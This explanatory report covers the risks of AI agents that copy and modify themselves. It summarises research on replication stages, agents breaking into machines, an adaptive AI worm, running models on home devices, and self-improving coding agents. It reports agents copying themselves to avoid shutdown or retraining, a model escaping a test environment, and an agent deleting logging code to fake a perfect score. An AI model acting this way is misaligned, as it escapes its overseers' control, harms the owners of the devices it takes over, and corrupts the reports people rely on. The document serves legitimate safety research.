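# Risks from large, decentralised populations of self-modifying AI agents

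## What a population of self-modifying AI agents is

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A population of self-modifying agents is a large number of agents that can copy themselves, change their own instructions or code, and pass those changes on to their copies. Evolution also requires copying with inherited change, so evolutionary biologists and philosophers have joined AI researchers in asking what would happen if such a population ran with nobody in charge. Lo and Zhao (2026) recount in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that, as early as 1991, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin argued that artificial organisms might one day take over from people the job of directing their own evolution. Agents have since copied themselves in tests, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point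 out in *Reply to Boudry*, but experts dispute how near the danger is.

### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

On its own, the model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into action. The scaffold supplies standing instructions, keeps a memory of earlier work (often as plain written notes) and offers tools such as a web browser or a command line. It also runs the control loop, in which the model proposes an action and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text.

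*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent into much the same parts: the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. It defines self-modification as a function, Π′ = f(Π, τ, r), where Π is the current agent, τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the modified agent. Any of the four parts may change, but some are easier to change than others. An agent can edit a note in seconds, while rewriting a tool or the control loop takes programming, and changing the weights takes further training, which requires data and processors.

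Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving only if its changes come from its own experience, last beyond the current task and are meant to improve its future performance. The biological definition of evolution is broader and includes even an error in an agent's notes, if the agent's copies inherit it.

All of these parts are files, and a computer can duplicate a file exactly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that developers can therefore spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of running instances. Whether a copy can run independently depends on where the model's weights are stored. In many agents, the scaffold sends each request over the internet to a company that keeps the weights on its servers. Such an agent can duplicate its scaffold and notes, but the copies stop working if the company closes the account.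 An agent built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can copy its weights as well. Strictly, self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy on another machine without human help, so transferring files that never run does not count.

### One owner or none

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of roughly 10,000 agents running at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao report that the agents explored different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 turning it into a proof that a computer could check. Lo and Zhao compare the search to evolution because it generated variants, kept the good ones and passed information on to later attempts. But one company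 set the goal, ran the agents and could have stopped all of them.

A population of AI agents is decentralised when no single person or organisation owns it, operates it or can switch all of it off. Its agents might run on rented servers, on home computers, and on machines whose owners do not know what they are hosting. Each agent may still have somebody who can switch it off. The size of the population matters little, since fifty agents scattered among forty owners are decentralised and ten thousand under one company's control are not.

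Some populations are only partly decentralised. For example, a thousand businesses might each run their own agents on a model rented from the same developer. The agents have no common owner, but the developer could halt them all by refusing their requests. If the businesses switched to downloaded open-weight models, no single party could halt all the agents.

### When copying becomes evolution

Copying alone does not make evolution. A computer worm that spreads in identical copies multiplies, and the last copy is the same as the first. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what else it takes in a short list that biologists and philosophers still argue over. Evolution by natural selection, wrote Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, rests on three principles:

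- Individuals in a population differ from one another.
- The different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce.

Lewontin deliberately left genes off the list, because any form of inheritance is enough, including culture. The list does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Selection can also act on things that aren't alive. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules copied themselves with the help of an enzyme, occasional copying errors produced variants, and the faster copiers took over. In one experiment, a variant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every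 minute. A variant's fitness, meaning the number of copies or successors it leaves, therefore depends on its environment.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a developer who lets a coding agent split a large task among copies of itself. A new copy starts with the instructions and notes that its parent had, and it may edit both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred copies are at work and each starts one successor before it shuts down. One of them loses a long job to a crash and adds an instruction to its notes to start two successors in case one fails. Both successors inherit the instruction and follow it. After seven rounds, 128 agents have the instruction and 99 don't. After ten rounds, 1,024 have it, about nine in ten of the population.

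Nobody chose that outcome. The line does not make the agents better at writing code, and no agent had to want to multiply. But the process stops if any one of Lewontin's conditions is missing. If the developer wipes the notes whenever a new copy starts, the line disappears with the agent that wrote it. If copies cannot write to their notes, no such line appears. If a scheduler gives every agent exactly one successor, the line stays at one agent in a hundred.

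The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry collects many of the gaps that philosophers have found in the list, and two of them matter for agents. The first is generation length. If two variants leave the same number of offspring per generation, one will still take over if its generations are half as long. Counts of an agent's successors should therefore cover a fixed stretch of time. The second gap, which the philosopher Samir Okasha identified, is that the parents with many offspring must also be the ones whose offspring resemble them. Suppose that some agents with a certain note start many copies, all from a clean file, while others with the same note pass it on faithfully but start hardly any. On average, the note is then associated with both high reproduction and inheritance, but it may still fail to spread.

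In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) turn the biological conditions into a checklist for a working agent system. They would check whether the system can create new instances on its own, whether its notes, tools or code persist from one instance to the next, whether anything varies them, whether some pressure, such as market success or evasion of controls, selects among the variants, and whether the agents can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts or robots. The last item, which has no counterpart in Lewontin, is included because software, unlike a bacterium, can run for years without interacting with anything beyond its own machine. Rana and Singh want auditors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?", where a lineage is a line of agents descended from one ancestor.

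One large difference from biology is that an agent can revise its notes for a reason, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to what would be useful. Lo and Zhao therefore distinguish three mechanisms. In Darwinian evolution, each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population changes only because some lineages outgrow others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned, as the coding agent did with its line about successors. In agent-directed evolution, an individual produces several variants of itself, tests them, keeps the best and decides how many to try. For example, a coding agent might draft ten versions of its notes, run each on a sample job and keep the best. Selection can still act on the results, because an accidental change that leaves more successors will tend to spread faster than a deliberate improvement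 that leaves fewer.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Who or what does the selecting matters a great deal for safety, though it makes no difference in Lewontin's scheme. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, drew the distinction that most later writers use. In a breeder setting, people set the criteria for success and control which variants reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, variants spread or disappear depending on how well they do in an open environment, and people gradually lose control.

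The philosopher Boudry discusses an example of breeding and an example of an ecosystem in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and scores that version on programming tests. The scores largely determine which agents become parents. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests. Tierra is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, and no person scores them. It is an ecosystem even though it runs inside a sealed environment, so a population can be an ecosystem without anything having escaped.

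Open-weight models are harder to classify, because thousands of users, hobbyists and rival firms copy and alter them for their own purposes. Müller and his co-authors say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage that Boudry quotes. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, since countless farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without any central plan, and selection still followed human preferences. Boudry's view fits the definitions better, at least as long as a person decides to make each new copy. Once agents start copies that no person decided on, the comparison with dog breeding no longer fits.

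Whether a population is in an ecosystem setting is a separate question from whether it is decentralised. The first depends on what determines which variants multiply, and the second on who could stop the population. The coding agents in the example were in an ecosystem setting, because the line about successors spread without anyone selecting it. But they were not decentralised, because they all belonged to one developer, who could have shut them down at any moment. Hobbyists who trade and improve open-weight agents, by contrast, form a decentralised population of breeders.

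### Open-ended evolution and unplanned capabilities

Evolution might stop after a small change. For example, a variant with a line in its notes file that doubles the number of copies could take over, and the population would then stay as it is if nothing better turned up. Open-ended evolution does not settle down like this. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) quotes a 1999 definition by Tim Taylor, in which the parts of such a system "continue to evolve new forms continuously, rather than grinding to a halt" at some stable position.

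Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) requires only that a system keep generating new structures or behaviours without falling into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. The system need not grow more complex. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) requires that the system's products become steadily harder to predict for an observer who stops learning. They must also be learnable, meaning that an observer who studies more of them predicts better. This second requirement excludes random noise, because studying more of it does not improve predictions.

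New forms do not necessarily bring new abilities, and abilities matter most for safety. An unplanned capability is an ability that no developer or operator aimed for and that the starting agents did not have. Suppose that after many generations the coding agents' notes contained a working method for persuading strangers to lend them server time. This would be an unplanned capability if the first agent could not have done it and nobody had asked for it. A skill would not count if the underlying model already had it from training, even if nobody had thought to try it. Nor would a skill that a criminal had bred into the agents on purpose, however dangerous.

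A group of agents may also have the ability even if no single agent does. Hammond and colleagues warn that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual". One agent might be good at finding idle servers, another at writing software that runs on them, and a third at persuading people to pay the bills. Testing each agent alone could miss what the three can do together.

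### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about these populations is a chain of claims, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. Agents can copy themselves without permission.
2. The copies inherit changes that earlier agents made or picked up.
3. The environment, and not people, determines which copies persist and multiply.
4. This process yields new abilities that nobody planned.
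5. The resulting population does great harm and is hard to stop.

The steps can fail separately. Agents might copy themselves without permission but always from the same master file, so identical programs would spread without evolving. Agents might pass on their changes while people keep control of reproduction, which would be a form of breeding and may carry its own dangers. An ecosystem of agents might form but stop developing once its members had become very good at copying themselves and at nothing else. New abilities might appear but be harmless, or be harmful but easy to shut down.

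Moderate disagreement about each step of a five-step chain like this can also lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain about 59%, while someone who gives each step 50% should give it about 3%.

Not all routes to harm involve all five steps. If someone builds a destructive agent and lets it copy itself, the agent can cause harm without inheritance, selection or new abilities, because it was dangerous from the start.

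## How AI agents copy themselves and keep running

To reproduce, an agent must gain access to another machine, move the model's weights and the scaffold there, install the software that runs the model, and start the copy. The copy must then keep running and be able to copy itself in turn. Since 2025 researchers have tested these stages in laboratories, and success rates have risen fast. But most tests used easy targets and agents instructed to spread, and the researchers and their critics disagree about how much those choices matter.

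### The stages of copying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, split self-replication into parts so that it could measure progress on each one. RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built there in 2025, is a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four areas:

- obtaining resources, such as money and rented computing power
- exfiltrating the weights, which means getting them off the servers where the developer keeps them
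- replicating onto new hardware, by installing and starting a copy
- persisting on that hardware for a long time

Some agents face only some of these obstacles. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal weights from guarded servers, and an agent that can break into machines does not need money to rent them.

RepliBench tests each part of self-replication separately, often with simulated payment firms and cloud providers. AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails at a necessary part probably cannot replicate, but that a model that passes every part might still fail to combine them. Black and colleagues tested five frontier models (the most capable at the time) and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on new machines.

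Even so, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. Air, Volkov and colleagues cite this result in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), along with a later AISI figure that shows measured self-replication ability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Copying to a machine within reach

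At about the same time, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the process from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 models to the same scaffold and gave each agent ten attempts to create a running copy of itself on another device. An attempt counted as a success only if both the model and the scaffold were running on the second device and responded to messages.

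Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The smallest of the eleven had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for that model to 70% for one with 123 billion parameters.

Pan and colleagues told the agents to replicate but did not tell them how. The scaffold's prompts did guide the models' reasoning by requiring them, at each step, to explain the current situation, list what was still missing, record what they had learned and plan three steps ahead. Nothing in those prompts is specific to copying, and Pan and colleagues describe the scaffold as generic.

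The scaffold may still explain part of the result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could do only a few of the tasks involved in replication, even though those models ranked well above the ones in the Fudan study on public leaderboards. Weaker models are unlikely to be better at copying themselves, so the gap probably comes from differences in the tests and scaffolds. Pan and colleagues complain that the two companies published too little about their scaffolds for anyone to check.

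The Fudan task was also an easy version of the problem. The agents already had a way into the target device, which was an isolated software environment on a server in the laboratory. Most of the work was ordinary system administration, such as moving files, installing missing software and starting programs. Pan and colleagues reply that the task is harder than installing a downloaded model, because the copy must have all the functions of the original, including the potential to replicate further. But each attempt ended when the first agent reported that it had finished, so the copies had no chance to replicate.

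### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the two missing steps. Their agents had to break into the target, and some of the copies then had to attack another machine.

In the basic test, a single prompt gave an agent the name of a target machine and instructed it to break in, find login details and install a complete copy of a model and scaffold. The target ran a web application with one security flaw of a common type, which the agent had to find. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful when the new copy responded to a request. Their percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

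| Model (release date, where given) | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 47 | 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 85 | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% |
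| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 25 | 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% |

Agents built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied their own weights. Agents built on Claude and GPT could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can spread a weaker one. Air and colleagues included these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up with Claude and GPT.

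Leaving out refusals substantially raises the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those runs, it produced a working copy about one time in seven. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and often stopped refusing when the prompt described the task as a contest or a safety test. Further training can also remove refusals from an open-weight model altogether.

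The rise from 6% to 81% within a year came from models getting better at moving a very large file and starting complicated software on an unfamiliar machine, not from better hacking. RepliBench had found models weak at both tasks. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only eight and had a working model in two. Claude Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs, copied the weights across in all 35 and had a working model in 29. Companies have since released stronger models than any in the table, so the best models could probably now succeed more often on this task.

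To test repeated copying, Air and colleagues rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt and did not intervene after that. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself, gave it the prompt and started it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each break-in used a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

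The demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but a separate set of runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gives a better idea of how often one would succeed. The model's success rate was 19% at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. At those rates, a line of agents with one attempt per target would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries. In most of these runs, the researchers' software launched the agent at each new step. When the agents had to launch their successors themselves, 2 of 32 runs produced a working copy. But a real agent could keep trying and attack many machines at once.

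Air and colleagues list the ways they made the task easier. Each target had a simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The login details for the rest of the machine were in places where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also had its target's address, and the target had the right processors. Air and colleagues answer that AI hacking skills are improving anyway, and that their main contribution is to show what can follow a successful break-in.

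That answer is fair, but it leaves out the search for targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most large models run on. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one. Only a small share of servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues themselves think that finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

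### A week on a mixed network

A worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, can get around this bottleneck if only some of its copies need a GPU. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). When it takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs an open-weight language model there. When it takes over a weaker machine, it installs only the agent software, which sends its prompts to a model on one of the captured GPU machines.

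Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws they exploit. Guan and colleagues' worm instead examines each machine and uses the language model to work out an attack. It can also read new security warnings, which allowed it to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

Guan and colleagues released the worm in 15 experiments, each lasting seven days, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network contained Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, all with common security flaws. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in each experiment averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any experiment was seven.

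The worm copied itself to almost nine in ten of the machines it controlled, a far higher rate than most models achieved in the Palisade tests. The rates are not directly comparable, because Guan and colleagues' scaffold had ready-made tools for common sequences of actions, and copies on weak machines did not have to install a model. Those copies relied on models running on GPU machines. If an owner disconnected the GPU machine that ran the model for a copy, the copy would be useless unless it could reach another one.

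Guan and colleagues also credit the scaffold for the success of a model small enough to run on one GPU. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues argue that small models reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, which a scaffold can supply when the model needs it. If they are right, tests with a plain scaffold will underestimate small models. Outsiders can't easily check this because the team withheld much of the design to avoid helping criminals.

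*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the worm did nothing to hide. It treats the experiment as stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can operate unnoticed. Guan and colleagues would agree that the worm did not hide, since they left out every improvement meant mainly for concealment. They also defend the flaws they chose as typical of real company networks. But even if each flaw is typical, it may not be typical for nearly every machine in a network to have one, and the share of machines that the worm reached depends heavily on how many were vulnerable.

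Guan and colleagues point out that an agent on a rented server needs someone to pay the bill, while a worm on stolen machines costs its author nothing more for each extra copy. The worm also has no account that an AI company could close. This applies well beyond the network in their paper.

### Cheap devices

Home devices such as television boxes and routers far outnumber GPU servers, and their owners rarely update them, but they are slow and have little memory. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether an AI model could run on such devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, might be only months away from copying themselves across them.

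Their evidence comes from several separate tests. No test combined all the stages on real home devices.

| Test | Hardware | What did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on cheap devices | 15 real Android TV boxes | The researchers split up and installed Gemma4-26B-A4B by hand | The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | Nine types, including a Mac and a small Nvidia board | Qwen3.5-9B installed another small model | It worked on eight of the nine |
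| Spreading through a network | Eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices | GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters | It reached all eight in four of five trials |

The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No box could hold the whole model, so each ran a small part and passed its results to the next.

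The second test concerns a practical obstacle for any program that spreads across many kinds of device. Conventional malware often needs a new version for each kind of hardware, while an AI model can read an error message and try something else. Zhou and Freeman also found that the copies' success rate at this task rose from 45% to as much as 84% when earlier copies had left them notes.

According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study, the network test required GLM-5.2 to install a much smaller model on all eight machines. It did so in every trial but one, when it reached seven. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has hundreds of billions of parameters and is itself far too large to run on a few TV boxes. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

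#### What the hardware allows

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model produces about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. An agent uses many tokens when it installs software, because it reasons about each command and each error. At this speed it would need 71 to 150 hours (three to six days) to set up one new copy, according to 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the experiment. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes for the same task on GPU servers.

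Zhou and Freeman estimate that a population of AI agents on home devices would take days to double, though they did not observe this happening. If it doubled every four days and lost no copies, a single copy would have about 130,000 descendants after ten weeks.

That many copies would need about two million boxes, at 15 per copy. Criminals have already hijacked devices on this scale. The Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices) infected more than two million, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. A population of that size would be hard to remove, but its devices together would have only about as much computing power as a small rented cluster of 40 Nvidia H100s, the GPUs that many data centres use for AI.

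The largest models are too large for such devices. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. If memory needs grew in proportion, one copy of such a model would occupy nearly 3,000 TV boxes, and it would probably run even more slowly because each token would pass through so many of them. For now, a population on home devices would have to consist of small models, though new devices increasingly include chips for running AI.

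#### The critics and the forecast

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it fell short of its headline. Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's programme of rewards for finding security flaws, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*.

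Anthropic had acknowledged much of this in its own write-up. Wright notes that Anthropic described one test, in which the break-in was trivial, as giving "an upper bound on real-world success". In another test, which involved two networks joined by a gateway machine, the researchers broke in and installed the model themselves. Anthropic also called a full rogue replicator theoretical for now.

Kurtzer is right that the tests do not show AI models spreading across people's homes. His point about open access is weaker against the finding that one small model could get another running on eight kinds of hardware, because that test covered what happens after access. The AI also does not have to break in itself. Kimwolf's operators got into two million devices without a self-copying model, and a criminal could use the same methods to get such a model onto its first devices.

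The forecast for the end of 2026 extrapolates a trend in the ECI, an index of general AI capability. Zhou and Freeman found that open models below 30 billion parameters had gained about 13.7 points a year, and calculated when a model of that size would match the score of GLM-5.2, which had completed the network test. As 虎嗅网 points out, the index does not directly measure how often an attack succeeds. Two models with the same score can differ a good deal in their ability to install software or recover from mistakes.

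Palisade's results from May may make the forecast more plausible. Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, and it had already copied its own weights across a chain of four machines. However, those machines had data-centre GPUs, and a model of the same size would run far more slowly on TV boxes. Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 by the forecast date, it will have done so on an unsecured network, and whether it could spread among real devices would depend on steps that the test left out.

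### Copying without an instruction

In all the main experiments, people told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues distinguish propensity, whether an agent tries to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed. Their results concern only capability.

Evidence is mixed on how readily agents try to copy themselves. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as the models became more capable. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and co-authors in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their workload put them under pressure and they had access to a cluster of machines. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained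 on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to move its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

These results suggest that models rarely copy themselves unprompted, but that researchers can construct situations in which they do. Such situations might also arise by accident among a very large number of working agents. One person's instruction could also be enough to start a population. In Palisade's four-machine chain, each agent passed its successor the weights and the original prompt, which included the human instruction to spread, and the last copy was as ready to attack another machine as the first had been.

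### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments produced a population that sustained itself on the open internet. Palisade's chain ran across real cloud providers, but the researchers had rented the machines and made them vulnerable, and they stopped the chain after three copies. Guan and colleagues' worm lasted for a week at a time on a sealed network. People had installed the model that ran on Anthropic's TV boxes, and agents spread only on imitation devices.

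Agents also did not copy a frontier company's private weights in any of these replication tests. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found and exploited real flaws and escaped from a test environment, but it did not copy its weights out. Running a copy of such a model would require its weights and a data centre's worth of hardware, and the use of that hardware would have to go unnoticed. The nearer prospect is a population of small open-weight models, which are weaker but whose weights do not have to be stolen.

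Persistence is the stage with the least evidence. A copy that works today may fail when the owner restarts the machine, changes a password or replaces the device. To survive, a population would have to gain machines faster than it lost them. A one-week test on a closed network of 33 machines is too short and too small to show whether it could.

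## How AI agents change themselves and pass the changes on

In most of the replication tests, each copy was the same as its parent. Zhou and Freeman's study was a partial exception, because copies got better at installing a model when earlier copies had left them notes. Such notes are a simple heritable change. Agents can also rewrite their tools and code, and some systems retrain their own weights. Researchers build self-modifying agents because the changes can greatly improve performance. Several groups have found that self-modification can also make agents less safe, although the opposite happened in one experiment.

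### What an agent can change

| Part | How the agent changes it | How long the change lasts | Whether a copy inherits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Edits a text file that the scaffold loads at the start of each session | Until the next edit | Yes, if the copy receives the edited file and not the original |
| Memory | Saves notes, or records of past tasks and their results | Until deletion, though a note has an effect only when the scaffold loads it | Yes, if the memory files go with the copy |
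| Tools | Writes or downloads a small program and stores it for reuse | Until removal, or until other software changes and breaks it | Yes, if the stored tools go with the copy |
| Scaffold code | Edits the program that runs it, then restarts | Until the next edit, but a bad edit can leave the agent unable to run | Yes, if the copy starts from the edited code |
| Weights | Trains the model further, often on data it generated itself | As long as the new weights file exists | Only if the copy receives the new weights |

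An agent also learns things that none of these files contain. Whatever it reads or works out during a session is lost at the end unless the agent or its scaffold saves it, so the scaffold largely determines which experiences can be passed on. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs agents on a user's own computer, saves a lot. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that OpenClaw agents kept what they had learned in six forms, including new text files, logs, Python code and the file that holds their core instructions. Finding out how such an agent has changed requires checking all six.

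Because changing the weights takes further training, most heritable changes in a population on home devices would be in text and code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice nobody can prove this for an AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

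1. **Pick a parent.** The system draws an agent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing offspring lower them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Rewrite its code.** The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and programs it into a new version of itself.
3. **Test the result.** The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
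4. **Keep it or discard it.** The system archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores lower than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0%. This run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

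The weights stayed the same, so all of the gain came from changes to the scaffold. For example, the first agent could only replace whole files, while later agents could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

Two comparison runs help to explain the result. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The archive let the system recover from such setbacks. The line that led to the best agent twice produced a version that scored lower than its parent.

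The gains also carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the first and best scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first scaffold scored 19.0% and the best 59.5%. A lineage could therefore keep much of its gains after moving to a new model.

People chose the tests, and the agents could not alter the code that picked parents. Even so, one agent cheated in a side experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing results for tools they had never run. The scaffold logged a marker whenever a tool ran, and the scoring program used these markers to detect invented results. The agent removed the logging code, despite an instruction not to change the markers, and received a perfect score without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that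 cheating was more common when the code was visible.

### Later self-improving agents

Researchers have since altered most parts of this loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent by the performance of all its descendants, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent offspring. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, instead of waiting for a new generation.

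*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a weakness in the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which assumes that a better programmer is also better at rewriting itself. That is plausible for coding agents, but an agent that gets better at a task such as reviewing essays may not get better at changing its own code. A hyperagent therefore contains both the program that does the task and the program that makes the changes, and it can rewrite both.

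Scores have risen too. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) reached 71.0% on SWE-bench. The best open, human-designed scaffold whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked scored 71.8%. Newer models explain less than half of the rise from 50%, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 56.7% when Weng and colleagues ran it with the same models they used for their own method. But Zhang and colleagues point out that newer models do well on coding tests with simpler scaffolds, so rewriting the scaffold may bring smaller gains on such tests in future.

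### Sideways inheritance

The difference between 71.0% and 56.7% came from letting agents learn from agents outside their own line of descent. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from unrelated bacteria, but it is easier for agents because a tool, a note or a set of instructions is a file that any agent with compatible software can load.

A change can spread much faster when agents copy it from each other than when they only inherit it from a parent. Suppose one agent in a population of a thousand writes a useful tool, and agents with the tool leave twice as many successors as those without it. If the tool passes only from parent to offspring, it takes about ten generations to reach half the population. If the agent instead puts the tool in a shared library that the others check every day, all thousand can have it by the next day.

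Sharing also combines inventions from different lines. With descent alone, a line can gain a useful tool that arose in another line only by inventing it again. In Weng and colleagues' system, two parents at a time pool their code changes, their logs and their attempts at tasks they failed. Each then uses the whole pool to write its own next version. For a fair comparison, Weng and colleagues produced the same number of agents with each method.

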